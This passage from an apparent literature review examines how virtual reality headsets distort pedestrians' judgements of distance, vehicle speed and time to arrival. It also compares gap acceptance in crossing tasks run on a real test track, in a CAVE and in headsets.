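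That gap also grew with distance. As the target moved from 1 m to 5 m, walked distances became more accurate in the real room, while percentage accuracy stayed roughly flat in the headsets. These results don't show whether the gap would keep growing at 20 m, but they are a reason not to treat an average over such short distances as a constant.

Results for other consumer headsets vary widely. The Quest paper lists studies of the HTC Vive with estimates from 66 to 102 per cent of the true distance, and studies of the Oculus Rift with estimates from 75 to 104 per cent. Since the same model can produce both strong compression and none, the scene, the task and the participants' earlier experience must matter a great deal, and a crossing study cannot take its error from a published figure for its headset.

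*On the strengths and weaknesses of virtual reality in distance estimation* (Kurpinar, Doğan and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 results from 29 studies published between 2014 and 2024 and found that people still judge distance less accurately in virtual reality than in real surroundings. Zhu and colleagues tested the Quest 3, a later model than the two in the classroom experiment, with targets within arm's reach. Participants reached short of the targets even when the software corrected the image for the exact position of each person's eyes.

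### What causes the compression

Researchers have tested most of the obvious suspects, and each seems to account for only part of the effect.

Kurpinar and colleagues found that the headset's weight was the significant factor in their analysis. Creem-Regehr and colleagues suggest that this weight might disturb people's sense of how far down they are looking. In earlier experiments, people overestimated that angle by a factor of about 1.5 even without a headset. To someone with eyes 1.6 m above the ground, a target on the ground 5 m away would then seem to lie 26.6 degrees below the horizon instead of 17.7, which corresponds to a distance of 3.2 m. Any additional error from the weight would shorten the apparent distance further.

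A headset's weight alone does not seem to be enough to make people underestimate distances. In experiments by Willemsen and colleagues, described by Renner and colleagues, people judged distances in a real room while wearing a mock headset with the weight and narrow view of a real one. They underestimated the distances, but by less than people usually do in virtual scenes. A headband of the same weight that left the view open had no significant effect. The statistical link between weight and underestimation across studies is also hard to interpret, because manufacturers made headsets lighter at the same time as they widened the view, sharpened the picture and improved the tracking.

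**Field of view.** Masnadi, Pfeil and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Field of View on Egocentric Distance Perception in Virtual Reality*, used one headset throughout and blacked out parts of the picture to vary the field of view. Their 56 participants walked blind to targets 3 to 6 m away. With a horizontal view of 165 degrees they stopped 64 cm short on average, compared with 71 or 72 cm at 110 and 45 degrees. The vertical view made no significant difference. The improvement of about 8 cm is less than 2% of the average target distance of 4.5 m, so a wider view would remove only a small part of the distance compression.

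The scene mattered much more. People stopped 88 cm short in outdoor scenes and 50 cm short in indoor ones, and 89 cm short in uncluttered scenes compared with 49 cm in cluttered ones. The errors were largest on a daylight street with no trees, houses or cars within 50 m, which is similar to the streets in many crossing studies. Each person saw only one of the four scenes, so differences between the groups, which had about 14 people each, could account for some of this. The experiment also had no real street for comparison, and people tend to underestimate real outdoor distances too. Still, adding parked cars and street furniture to a virtual street takes little effort and is more likely to help than a headset with a wider field of view.

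**Graphics quality.** Thompson and colleagues showed people the same lobby as stereo photographs, a simple textured model and a wireframe, and participants underestimated distances by about 50 per cent in all three. Maruhn and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants saw their real surroundings through a head-mounted camera. They still underestimated distances by 23 per cent, compared with 4 per cent with the naked eye. The Quest 2 has more pixels than the Quest, but participants judged distances no more accurately with it. A more realistic street may make participants feel more present, but it is unlikely to correct their distance judgements.

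The stereo image is geometrically wrong if a headset draws the scene for eyes in a slightly different place from the wearer's. Zhu and colleagues used an eye tracker to remove such errors, then added them back one at a time while 32 people reached for targets without seeing them. Moving the virtual cameras too far forward changed people's reach about as much as expected from the geometry. A 12 mm mismatch between the spacing of the wearer's eyes and that of the display had far less effect than expected, and in a separate test people noticed a mismatch only when it reached about 6 mm. The mismatch matters even less at longer range, where disparity is weak. A small error in the spacing will not ruin the data from a crossing study, but researchers should still set it for each participant.

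Scaling the picture wrongly is a bigger problem. If the computer fits a wider view of the scene onto the screen than the screen covers in the viewer's field of view, every object looks smaller and therefore further away. Several teams have increased distance estimates this way, in one headset to the point of overestimation. Such scaling could in principle offset the compression of perceived distance, but it also changes the apparent size of every car and the angle at which every point on the road appears.

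### What reduces it

Interrante and colleagues, whose work Creem-Regehr and colleagues review, found that people judged distances more accurately in a virtual copy of a room if they had already seen the real one. The benefit can carry over when participants start in a copy of the room they are standing in and then move into a different virtual place. A crossing study could therefore start participants in a virtual copy of the laboratory with a door onto the street. The improvement may be limited to some judgements, though, since one experiment found that blind walking improved but size estimates did not.

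Walking around the virtual scene with open eyes is the remedy with the most support. It lets people compare how the view changes with how far they have walked. Kelly and colleagues found that it improved judgements of size as well as blind walking, which suggests that the whole space had come to look larger. Learning to take longer steps should improve only blind walking. The effect on size was weaker, so some of the improvement in blind walking probably comes from adjusted steps.

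*The effect of viewing-only, reaching, and grasping on size perception* cites evidence that simulated walking, in which the view moves but the person does not, is not enough to produce this benefit. Participants who cross the virtual road with a hand controller, as in the truck experiment by Ye and colleagues, would therefore miss most of it unless they also walked.

Maruhn and colleagues tested walking in the setting most like a crossing study. Thirty students wore an HTC Vive and stood in a virtual Munich street with houses, parked cars and lane markings. They looked at a marker 3.0 to 3.5 m away, and on most trials they walked to it and back before the street disappeared. They then estimated the distance in one of six ways: naming a number, walking the distance, imagining the walk, pointing from a position 1.5 m to the side, throwing a real bean bag or throwing a virtual ball.

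The team also changed how far participants had to walk to reach the marker. At a gain of 0.8, participants walked 1.25 m for each virtual metre, and at a gain of 1.2 they walked about 0.83 m. The farther they had physically walked, the longer their later estimates were. The effect was strongest when they walked the estimate, but it also appeared in verbal estimates and bean-bag throws, so they were not merely repeating a remembered number of steps. Pointing and virtual throwing did not show this trend, perhaps because pointing was very erratic and people struggled to control the virtual ball.

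Participants underestimated distances by about 8 per cent overall, and by only 2 per cent when they gave verbal estimates. In his later dissertation, Maruhn concludes that natural walking can improve distance perception compared with standing still. The small error is encouraging for crossing studies that let people walk, but the conditions were favourable. Everyone had walked around the street for two minutes beforehand, each view lasted 15 seconds and nothing moved. The team did not test the same people on a real street.

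The effect of the gain is a concern for laboratories with little floor space. Qi and Menozzi's experiment doubled movement, a gain of 2.0. This is far outside the range that Maruhn and colleagues tested, but if the trend continues, it would make the street seem narrower. Researchers cannot safely use a gain to cancel compression either, because a gain of 0.8 led people to walk about 150 per cent of the displayed distance when estimating it.

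Seeing a virtual body often helps people judge distances too. Mohler and colleagues, cited by Renner and colleagues, found that participants' estimates were more accurate when they had an avatar that copied their movements. The avatar might act as a ruler, or seeing it move might help people match their actions to the scene. Motionless avatars helped in one experiment but not in another. Apart from its effect on distance estimates, an avatar might also change decisions to cross, because people may take different risks when they can see a body that a car could hit.

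An avatar also affects where people think their eyes are. By the formula above, someone with an eye height of 1.5 m who sees the street from a camera at 1.7 m should underestimate every distance along the ground by 12 per cent. People's actual judgements follow the formula only loosely. Leyrer and colleagues lowered the viewpoint by 50 cm and found that people walked further, as predicted, but only if they felt that the avatar's body was their own. Raising it by 50 cm did not change how far they walked. A simulator avoids the problem if it tracks head height correctly, but a fixed camera height could affect children and tall adults differently.

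### From a target on the floor to a car down the road

Most of these experiments used targets a few metres away, because participants had to be able to walk to them indoors. The farthest targets were at 5 m in the classroom experiment, 6 m in the experiment by Masnadi and colleagues, and 3.5 m in the one by Maruhn and colleagues. These distances are about the width of one or two traffic lanes, so the results apply quite directly to how wide a virtual road looks. In a typical crossing study, though, the car is much further away when the participant decides whether to cross. At 50 km/h, a car that will arrive in 4 s is 56 m away.

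Gagnon, Buck and colleagues note in *Far Distance Estimation in Mixed Reality* that most studies stop at about 30 m, and that the few that go further disagree about whether people underestimate or overestimate distances. Their participants judged distances from 25 to 500 m in a real outdoor scene, shown through cameras on a headset. This isolates the effect of looking through a display, but a computer-generated street could add other errors.

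The error may also be different at longer distances. According to *Static Estimation of Vista-Space Egocentric Distance with Iterative Feedback*, people judging distances beyond about 30 m rely more on visual perspective and learned calibration than on physical interaction with the scene. Walking is the best-supported remedy at short range, but it may therefore help less in judging the distance of a car 56 m away. Creem-Regehr and colleagues describe one experiment in which walking among objects 1 to 5 m away also improved judgements at 7 to 11 m, and another in which walking to objects 1 or 2 m away did not help even at 4 or 5 m.

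The gap between two cars is a different kind of distance, because neither end is where the observer stands. Maruhn and colleagues cite an experiment by Doric and colleagues in which people in virtual traffic overestimated the gaps between vehicles. A participant could therefore see the road as narrower and the gap as longer than they are, and both errors would make crossing look easier. Stretching the whole virtual street by a third, to offset average estimates of 74 per cent of the true distance, would make people overestimate the gaps even more.

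## Perception experiments: speed and time to arrival

To cross safely, a pedestrian needs to know when a car will arrive. The car's image grows as it approaches, and the way it grows gives the time to arrival without any estimate of distance or speed. People in a headset could therefore misjudge distances and still judge arrival times correctly, as long as they can see the growth and use it.

### How the image of a car grows

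A car's visual angle is the angle between its left and right edges, as the pedestrian sees them. For a car of width w at distance d, the angle in radians is about

θ ≈ w/d

If the car approaches at a constant speed v, the angle grows at a rate of about

θ′ ≈ wv/d²

Dividing the angle by its rate of growth gives

τ = θ/θ′ = d/v

which is the time to arrival. The car's width cancels out, so the ratio works equally well for a truck of unknown size. Psychologists call it tau, a concept that Lee introduced to the study of perception in 1976.

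A car 1.8 m wide and 4 s away at 30 km/h is 33 m from the pedestrian, spans 3.1 degrees and grows by 0.77 degrees per second. At 50 km/h it is 56 m away, spans 1.9 degrees and grows by 0.46 degrees per second. Tau is 4 s in both cases, but the faster car looks smaller and grows more slowly, so a pedestrian who notices its size alone or its growth rate alone will think there is more time.

Tau is exact only if the car keeps a constant speed and heads straight for the observer. A change in speed introduces a large error. A pedestrian at the kerb stands slightly to one side of the car's path, but this adds little error while the car is tens of metres away.

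A headset that draws the street from the correct viewpoint shows the car at the same visual angle as on a real street, so tau, the ratio of that angle to its rate of growth, is also the same. Even if the software drew the whole scene 10 per cent too small, the angle and its rate of growth would shrink by the same proportion, leaving tau unchanged.

### The same car in pixels

Participants can only use this growth if the screen is sharp enough to show it. Oberfeld, Wessels and Büttner (2022), in *Overestimated time-to-collision for quiet vehicles*, used an HTC Vive Pro, which has a display 1440 pixels wide for each eye and a nominal field of view of 110 degrees, or about 13 pixels per degree. The newer headset in the experiment by Ye, Li and colleagues has about 22 pixels per degree if its field of view is also 110 degrees. Someone with normal sight can make out details a sixtieth of a degree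 wide, so a screen would need about 60 pixels per degree to match their eyes.

| Car 1.8 m wide, 4 s away | 30 km/h | 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Older headset: width | 41 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Older headset: growth per second | 10 pixels | 6 pixels |
| Newer headset: width | 69 pixels | 41 pixels |
| Newer headset: growth per second | 17 pixels | 10 pixels |
| Screen as sharp as normal sight: width | 186 pixels | 111 pixels |
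| Screen as sharp as normal sight: growth per second | 46 pixels | 28 pixels |

These figures are averages across the screen, and published fields of view differ. Postuma, de Haan and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, give a horizontal field of view of about 90 degrees for the Vive Pro Eye, which has the same number of pixels as the Vive Pro. At 90 degrees, the car at 50 km/h would be 30 pixels wide instead of 24.

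Either way, participants have little visual information to use. Suppose someone in the older headset watches a car approach at 50 km/h for half a second. Its image widens by 3.5 pixels if the car starts 4 s away and by 2.2 pixels if it starts 5 s away. The participant has to distinguish the two cases by a difference of about one pixel in growth, or by the difference in image size. Oberfeld and colleagues accepted only participants who could see details of a sixtieth of a degree, but each pixel in their headset was more than four times that wide.

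The problem is probably somewhat smaller than the calculation suggests. Graphics software shades the pixels along an edge, so a car can look different after growing by less than a pixel, and people can notice shifts smaller than the finest detail they can read. Still, a coarse screen probably makes people rely less on growth and more on size. Feldstein (2024), in *Design and Validation Techniques for Highly Immersive Simulator Systems*, notes that other depth cues can support judgements when growth is hard to see, for example when contrast is low. If people do rely more on size, the errors should be largest for fast cars, which are further away at any given time to arrival. Researchers could test this by showing the same people the same cars at two resolutions.

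Frame rate matters much less for a distant car. At 90 frames per second, the image of the car at 50 km/h widens by only 0.07 pixels per frame, or one pixel about every 15 frames, so doubling the frame rate would add almost no information about its approach. Frame rate matters more when participants turn their heads, because at a turning speed of 90 degrees per second, their view of the street shifts by one degree between frames.

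### Why judging by distance is dangerous

Suppose a pedestrian will cross in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h only if it is at least 40 m away, a gap of 4.8 s. The smallest gap they will accept at 50 km/h depends on the cue they use.

| Cue | Shortest gap accepted at 30 km/h | Shortest gap accepted at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, or size of the image | 4.8 s | 2.9 s |
| Rate of growth | 4.8 s | 3.7 s |
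| Tau | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |

A pedestrian who accepts any gap in which the car is at least 40 m away may have as little as 4.8 s at 30 km/h and 2.9 s at 50 km/h. Crossing a 3.5 m lane at 1.4 m/s takes 2.5 s, which leaves 2.3 s to spare in front of the slower car and only 0.4 s in front of the faster one. If the pedestrian instead waits for a fixed rate of growth in the car's visual angle, the accepted time gap is inversely proportional to the square root of the car's speed. Only a pedestrian who uses tau, the ratio of the visual angle to its rate of growth, accepts the same time gap at both speeds.

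People seem to use size as a cue even when tau is available. In experiments by DeLucia and others that Feldstein reviews, participants judged that large objects would arrive sooner than small ones with the same time to arrival. This size-arrival effect also appeared with simulated and filmed traffic, where people judged that cars and vans would arrive sooner than motorcycles. The effect may help explain why participants in the port study by Che and colleagues wanted longer gaps in front of large trucks, although they may also have been more afraid of large trucks.

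The effect does not always occur. Van der Kamp and colleagues moved glowing balls of different sizes towards people in a dark room, and the effect appeared only when participants used one eye. The balls were real and close enough for the difference between the two eyes' images to help. That difference is much less useful for judging a car 56 m away in a headset.

### Can distance compression explain crossing errors?

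If a headset makes distances look about a quarter too short, the geometry suggests that cars will seem to arrive later than they really will, even though they look closer, and that people will not be cautious enough. This prediction comes from the derivation below, not from an experiment.

Suppose that everything in the scene looks shorter by the same factor k. A car at distance d appears to be at kd. Because every metre it travels also looks shorter, its speed appears to be kv. The apparent time to arrival is

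kd/kv = d/v

which is correct. With k = 0.74, a car 56 m away at 50 km/h looks like a car 41 m away at 37 km/h, and both arrive in 4 s. But a 7 m road looks only 5.2 m wide. At 1.4 m/s the pedestrian needs 5 s to cross it and expects to need 3.7 s. A gap of 4 s, which is a second too short, therefore looks just long enough. Equal shrinkage should make people cross more readily than they would on a real road.

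This conclusion depends on several assumptions, any of which could fail:

- **Walking speed.** The pedestrian has to compare the shrunken road with their normal walking speed. Someone who has already walked around the virtual street may have learned that each step covers less of it than expected. The road and the steps then shrink together, and the error disappears.
- **A distance rule.** A pedestrian who waits until a car looks 40 m away will wait until it is really 54 m away. At 50 km/h this lengthens the accepted gap from 2.9 to 3.9 s, so compression makes this pedestrian more cautious.
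- **Knowledge of speed.** People may assume that traffic in a town drives at 50 km/h, whatever the image looks like. If they combine the correct speed with a compressed distance, a car that is 4 s away seems only 3 s away.
- **Uneven compression.** Suppose that distances look more compressed the longer they are, so that perceived distance grows in proportion to d to the power 0.9. The car then looks closer than it is, but its approach looks slower still, and an arrival time of 4 s appears to be 4.4 s.

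Compression could thus make people bolder, more cautious or neither, depending on how they judge the car. It also poorly explains errors that change with the car's speed, since the same factor k applies to fast and slow cars. According to Postuma and colleagues, people seem to choose more unsafe gaps in virtual reality than in real life, especially in front of faster cars, possibly because they find it hard to see a virtual car's speed. That pattern fits the pixel calculation better than it fits equal shrinkage.

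### Measuring judgements of arrival time

People are bad at estimating arrival times in numbers, so researchers usually have them respond with an action instead. In the most common task, a car approaches for a few seconds and then vanishes. Participants imagine that it keeps coming and press a button when they think it would have arrived. The time between the car's disappearance and the button press is their estimate of the time to arrival, which researchers also call time to collision or time to contact.

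Feldstein combined the results of 11 experiments with realistic scenes and found that estimates of time to arrival rose by about 0.75 s for each second of actual time. People usually expected the vehicle to arrive earlier than it would have. Schiff and Oldak, who ran one of the experiments, suggested that this is a useful bias towards safety.

The 75 per cent figure is close to the 74 per cent that experiments on distance often find, but neither should be treated as the cause of the other. Compressing distance and speed equally leaves arrival time unchanged, and two of the 11 experiments took place in real surroundings, where no headset could have compressed either. The experiments also differed greatly in design, and some put the participant in the moving vehicle.

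Pedestrians do not always err on the safe side when a car is about to reach them. Oberfeld and colleagues had 28 people stand at the edge of a virtual street in Berlin while a red car approached at 10, 30 or 50 km/h. The car was visible and audible for 3 s, then vanished when it was 2, 3.5 or 5 s away. Participants overestimated the two shorter times by about 0.2 s and underestimated the longest by about 0.4 s. They therefore thought they had slightly more time than they did when the car was 2 s away, which is too soon to step out safely.

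Part of this pattern probably comes from the task. When people judge a series of times, their answers drift towards the middle of the range. An experiment with times of 4 to 8 s might therefore have found that people overestimate 4 s, while one with times of 1 to 4 s might have found that they underestimate it. Participants also have to keep time after the car has disappeared, which pedestrians don't need to do at a real kerb. The task is better suited to comparing conditions than to measuring the size of people's errors in seconds.

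When Oberfeld and colleagues' participants could see the car, their estimates of its time to arrival increased with its speed, even though the actual times were the same. The size-arrival effect predicts this, because at equal arrival times a faster car is further away and looks smaller. The experiment had no real street for comparison, so it cannot show whether the headset made the effect stronger.

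### Loud and quiet cars

Many virtual streets are silent. In Postuma and colleagues' study, for example, participants could rely only on what they saw. Whether the lack of sound matters depends mostly on what the car is doing.

Oberfeld and colleagues recorded a petrol car and an electric car with four microphones on each vehicle. They played the sounds through a ring of 16 loudspeakers around the participant, who heard each car approach along the street. They presented each car at two sound levels 10 dB apart, a difference that makes one sound about twice as loud as the other. On half of the trials, the car was invisible.

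| | Louder car | Quieter car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 2.50 s | 3.24 s | 0.74 s |
| Sound and picture | 3.48 s | 3.62 s | 0.14 s |

People expected the quieter car to arrive later, much as they expect smaller cars to. When they could see the car, the difference shrank to a seventh of a second, the time a pedestrian takes to walk about 20 cm. When petrol and electric cars were equally loud, people's estimates for them were almost identical.

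The effect of loudness may be even smaller on a real street. The electric car was about 10 dB quieter than the petrol car at 10 km/h, but at that speed loudness had no significant effect on estimates for visible cars. The effect was strongest at 50 km/h, where tyre noise makes the two cars sound more alike.

The arrangement of trials also affects estimates of arrival time. In *The effect of vehicle sound power on auditory time-to-collision estimation* (2026), 22 people estimated when cars would arrive from sound alone. When loud and quiet cars alternated at random, people expected the quiet ones to arrive 1.17 s later than the loud ones. When each block of trials contained only loud or only quiet cars, the difference was 0.29 s. In the first block, before anyone had heard both kinds, the difference was 0.21 s and not statistically significant, although with 11 people in each group the test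 could have detected only a very large effect.

Random alternation may have drawn attention to loudness, but the random session always came second, so practice could account for some of the change. Real traffic also mixes loud and quiet vehicles, which makes the larger figure less artificial than it might seem. The same concern about attention applies to AV experiments that switch an eHMI on and off from trial to trial, since the contrast could make participants pay more attention to the display than they would on a street.

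Loudness affects crossing decisions as well as estimates. *Quieter vehicles result in riskier street-crossing decisions* reports that people accepted shorter gaps in front of quieter vehicles whether or not they could see the vehicle, though when they could, what they saw mattered more than loudness.

Sound can also change how safe people feel without improving their judgements. In *Bridging the Gap between Micro-scale Traffic Simulation and 4D Digital Cityscapes* (Jiao, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), 20 people explored a virtual junction in Zurich. On a five-point scale, they rated their safety in fast traffic at 3.15 with sound and 2.40 without. Everyone experienced each scene with sound first, so the order may have contributed to the difference. A silent simulator could therefore lower safety ratings even where it barely affects judgements of arrival time.

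### Cars that speed up or slow down

For a car that is accelerating, tau gives the wrong answer. If the car is moving at speed v, accelerates at a and will really arrive after time T, someone who assumes that its speed will stay the same expects it after

T + aT²/2v

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s takes 2.3 s to cross a 3.25 m lane. A car 24.4 m away at 28 km/h would arrive in 3.1 s at constant speed, but in 2.3 s if it accelerated at 2.37 m/s². A pedestrian who ignored the acceleration would expect to finish crossing 0.8 s before the car arrived, when in fact it would arrive just as they finished.

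People largely ignore acceleration when they have only visual information, and practice does not seem to correct this. *Trial-by-trial feedback fails to improve the consideration of acceleration* is the title of one paper from this line of research. Engine noise helps much more. Wessels, Zähme and Oberfeld ran an experiment with 25 people, which Oberfeld presented at an acoustics conference. Participants overestimated the arrival time of an accelerating petrol car when they could only see it, and adding the car's sound largely removed the error.

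Electric cars do not give the same help. Wessels et al. (2022) had 30 people judge accelerating cars they could see and hear. Some of the electric cars played the artificial warning sound that regulations require at low speed. The team fitted a statistical model to the estimates to predict the error for a car 5 s away, moving at about 27 km/h and accelerating at 2 m/s².

| Car | Predicted overestimate |
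|---|---|
| Petrol | Close to zero |
| Electric with warning sound | About 1.0 s |
| Electric without warning sound | About 1.5 s |

Ignoring the acceleration completely would have produced an error of 3.4 s by the formula above. Participants did better, even with the quiet electric car, though the general tendency to underestimate long times may have hidden part of their error. The warning sound was also less useful when the car accelerated more gently, and it made no measurable difference at 0.6 m/s² from a starting speed of 20 km/h.

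The cars in that experiment accelerated slightly differently, partly because the petrol car had a manual gearbox. Oberfeld-Twistel and Huisman (2024), in *Pedestrians' street-crossing decisions compared between conventional and electric vehicles*, corrected this by giving every simulated car identical movement. Their 16 participants watched a car for 2 s and then decided whether they would cross a single lane. The researchers had measured each person's walking speed, so they could calculate how often a decision would have led to a collision if the car did not brake.

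Participants made riskier decisions in front of accelerating cars. The increase in risk was small for the petrol car and largest for the electric car without a warning sound. Adding the warning sound again helped only slightly. Making all the cars equally loud reduced the differences between them, but not significantly, so loudness is probably not the main reason petrol cars are easier to judge. A petrol engine also changes pitch as it speeds up, and this change is much less audible in an electric motor.

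Leblond, Baurès and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with a much simpler sound in *Audiovisual estimation of Time-to-contact*. Twenty students judged when a ball on a flat screen would reach them. Acceleration lengthened their estimates, relative to the actual times, by 0.46 s, both when they only saw the ball and when they also heard a tone that grew louder but stayed at the same pitch. The ball moved at 30 m/s or more, far faster than a car in town, so the size of the error can't be applied to street traffic.

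Braking matters more than acceleration in studies of AVs, because the question is usually whether pedestrians realise that the vehicle will yield. Leblond and colleagues note that people expect a slowing object to arrive sooner than it does, since they assume that its speed will stay the same. This could be one reason why so few crossings in Lee and colleagues' experiment happened while the car was slowing down. But the participants may have noticed the braking and waited to be sure that the car would stop.

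A display could show pedestrians the acceleration they fail to see. In *A binary acceleration signal reduces overestimation in pedestrians' visual time-to-collision estimation*, Wessels and Oberfeld (2024) used virtual reality to test a signal that showed whether a vehicle was accelerating, but not by how much. The signal reduced participants' overestimates of time-to-collision. Participants heard no engine noise, so the signal may look more useful in the simulator than it would be on a street where pedestrians can hear a petrol engine. The silent simulation is closer to an encounter with a quiet electric AV.

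## The same crossing task on a test track and in simulators

To cross a road, a pedestrian has to judge when a car will arrive, decide whether that leaves enough time, and set off. An error in the first judgement can grow or shrink in the later steps. Researchers therefore give people the same crossing task with real and virtual cars to see how much their behaviour differs.

Schwebel, Gaines and Severson (2008), in *Validation of virtual reality as a tool*, made one of the first such comparisons, with 74 adults and 102 children. In the simulator, participants stood on a kerb in front of three monitors and stepped off when they felt it was safe to cross. A virtual figure then crossed for them at the participant's usual walking speed. At the real road, adults crossed when they chose to, while children only called out or took two steps. Participants who were careful in one setting tended to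 be careful in the other, which the team took as evidence that the simulator was valid.

A correlation like this can hold even when the two settings produce very different values. If three people have 6, 9 and 12 s to spare on a real road and 3, 5 and 7 s in a simulator, the correlation is perfect, even though the simulator roughly halves their safety margins. Feldstein later obtained the raw data and found such a difference among 72 of the adults. They accepted gaps averaging 14.65 s on the road, with 8.95 s to spare after crossing, and 9.72 s in the simulator, with 4.97 s to spare.

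Some of that difference may come from the traffic. The real road carried slightly more cars per minute, but real traffic tends to arrive in bunches with long gaps between them, and the simulator may have had fewer of these gaps. Participants also could not make the virtual figure hurry. Researchers need to control the cars in both settings to separate the effect of the simulator from that of the traffic.

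### Two cars on a campus road in Garching

Schneider and colleagues ran the crossing task on a parking lot at the Technical University of Munich's campus in Garching, with a single straight lane 4.8 m wide. Two cars approached from the right at 30 or 50 km/h, between 1 and 5 s apart, and the team used a laser sensor on the bonnet to adjust the gap. They then built a virtual copy of the lot for their CAVE and headset. A separate group of 30 adults aged 20 to 35, half of them men, took part in each setting. Each person saw every combination of gap and speed twice.

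Participants stepped forward when they would have started to cross, but did not walk across. On the track, this kept them out of the way of the cars. In all three settings, it also meant they never had to hurry or turn back after misjudging a gap.

Overall, participants accepted 47.5 per cent of gaps on the track, 45.0 per cent in the CAVE and 36.0 per cent in the headset. The rates for each gap, averaged over the two speeds, show more of what happened:

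| Gap | Track | CAVE | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 2 s | 7% | 14% | 2% |
| 3 s | 47% | 44% | 23% |
| 4 s | 85% | 73% | 63% |
| 5 s | 99% | 93% | 93% |

Linear interpolation between these points gives critical gaps of about 3.1 s on the track, 3.2 s in the CAVE and 3.7 s in the headset. An engineer who relied on the headset value would overestimate the gap that pedestrians need by more than half a second.

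People accepted more of the very short gaps and fewer of the long ones in the CAVE than on the track, so they separated safe gaps from unsafe ones less sharply. These two differences cancel out, and the CAVE seems to match the track almost perfectly if a researcher compares only the overall rates or only the critical gaps.

People also started later in both simulators than on the track. On the track, most stepped forward before the first car had completely passed. In the simulators, the typical participant moved just as the first car cleared their path when the cars were travelling at 30 km/h, and slightly later at 50 km/h. Using a statistical model, the team estimated the delay at 0.4 to 0.5 s for a 3 s gap.

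In the CAVE, people waited even longer when the gap was longer, by about 0.1 s for each extra second of gap. The CAVE could not show a car directly in front of the participant because it had no floor projection, so people may have waited, when they had time, to see the first car reappear on the other side.

### How many crossings would have ended in a collision

Schneider and colleagues used each person's walking speed to calculate in which accepted crossings they would still have been in the second car's path when it arrived. These made up 3.8 per cent of accepted crossings on the track (11 crossings), 11.5 per cent in the CAVE (31) and 2.8 per cent in the headset (6). Because the counts are small, a few reckless participants could have changed the percentages considerably.

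By this measure, people were safest in the headset, mostly because they turned down the short gaps. When they accepted a gap of 3 s or more, their estimated safety margins were 0.1 to 0.3 s shorter than on the track for a gap of the same length, because they started later. Most of these differences were not statistically significant. People on the track accepted 2 s gaps more often than people in the headset, but partly made up for it by starting early.

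The calculation also assumes that everyone would have kept to their usual walking speed. Several participants said they would normally walk faster to get through a short gap, so some of the collisions would probably not have happened.

### Did speed matter only in the simulators?

A pedestrian who judges cars by their time to arrival should accept a 3 s gap equally often at 30 and 50 km/h. On the track, overall acceptance was 47 per cent at one speed and 48 per cent at the other. In both simulators it rose with speed, from 41 per cent at 30 km/h to 49 per cent at 50 km/h in the CAVE, and from about a third to about 40 per cent in the headset. This would happen if people relied on distance, because a faster car is farther away for the same time gap.

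Schneider and colleagues found a statistically significant effect of speed on acceptance in both simulators but not on the track. This does not establish that the effects differ, because similar results can fall on either side of the significance threshold. In their model, the estimated effect on the track was about two thirds of that in the simulators, and its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to well above either simulator's estimate. The track results are therefore compatible with no effect or with one as large as in the simulators.

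Gap acceptance in the headset was closer to gap acceptance on the track at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h. Schneider and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign that people perceive fast cars better in a headset. People may accept a gap on the track because they have judged the car's distance and speed correctly, but accept the same gap in the headset because they have underestimated both.

Some of the differences could also come from the participants, since each setting had different people. The track group was in Germany and both simulator groups were in France. Schneider and colleagues consider a cultural explanation unlikely, citing research that suggests Germans are, if anything, more patient, which would have made the track group accept fewer gaps. Still, with only 30 people per group, one group could have included more risk-takers by chance.

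### One car and a step back

Feldstein and Dyszak avoided this problem by testing the same 30 people with real and virtual cars. Participants stood ready to cross at the edge of a one-way road on the same campus while a single car approached at 30, 35 or 40 km/h. They stepped back when they felt it was no longer safe to cross. Each person saw every speed five times in both settings, and half of them started with the virtual cars.

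The real cars used cruise control, and a laser speed gun measured the distance to the car when the participant stepped back through a light beam. Participants saw the virtual street in an Oculus Rift DK2, an early headset for developers.

On average, participants stepped back when the real car was 2.80 s away and when the virtual car was 2.06 s away. The difference grew with the car's speed:

| Speed | Real car: time | Virtual car: time | Real car: distance | Virtual car: distance |
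|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 2.83 s | 2.32 s | 23.6 m | 19.3 m |
| 35 km/h | 2.80 s | 2.02 s | 27.2 m | 19.6 m |
| 40 km/h | 2.80 s | 1.87 s | 31.1 m | 20.7 m |

With real cars, people allowed the same time at every speed, so they stepped back when the car was farther away if it was moving faster. With virtual cars, they stepped back at roughly the same distance at every speed, which left them less time with faster cars. A statistical test clearly showed that the effect of speed differed between the two settings. This is better evidence than Schneider and colleagues' comparison of a significant effect with a non-significant one, though both experiments found a difference in the same direction.

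Feldstein and Dyszak suggest that the headset's low resolution made the car's approach hard to see, which fits the pixel calculations for distant cars. They also mention that people may feel less threatened by a virtual car. This could explain why people let virtual cars come closer in general, but it doesn't as easily explain why the difference grew with speed.

The finding may apply mainly to young adults. The participants were 21 years old on average, and Feldstein cites earlier experiments in which older people relied on distance even with real cars. Older participants might therefore have relied on distance both on the track and in the simulator. A researcher who tested only older people could conclude that the simulator was valid and then mistakenly use it to study young people.

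The times are also not critical gaps in the usual sense. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s would need 3.1 s to cross this 4.4 m lane, so even in front of the real car, people on average stepped back slightly too late to have crossed the whole lane at that pace. This is partly because the car kept approaching while they reacted and moved their feet. If that delay was the same in both settings, it would not affect the difference between their times.

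The headset showed everyone the street from a height of 1.8 m, although the participants' eyes were on average about 1.67 m above the ground. This mismatch seems not to have mattered, because people whose real and virtual heights differed most did not show a larger difference in their decisions.

### A comparison that found little difference

Researchers at Virginia Tech reached a more favourable conclusion about virtual reality. In *Virtual Reality as a Tool to Evaluate Pedestrian Safety* (Bhagavathula, Williams and colleagues, 2020), participants saw an approaching vehicle in matching real and virtual places. They indicated whether they intended to cross, estimated the vehicle's speed and distance, and rated how safe and risky crossing would be. Intention to cross, distance estimates, and safety and risk ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the real and virtual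 settings, but speed estimates and presence did.

Schneider and colleagues discuss an earlier paper on this work, *The Reality of Virtual Reality* (2018). They report that people judged the virtual vehicle to be faster than the real one and felt less present in the virtual place than in the real one. People also intended to cross less often in virtual reality than in the real setting, where the figure was 26.5 per cent. This last difference was not statistically significant, so the study is at most weak evidence that a headset makes people more cautious.

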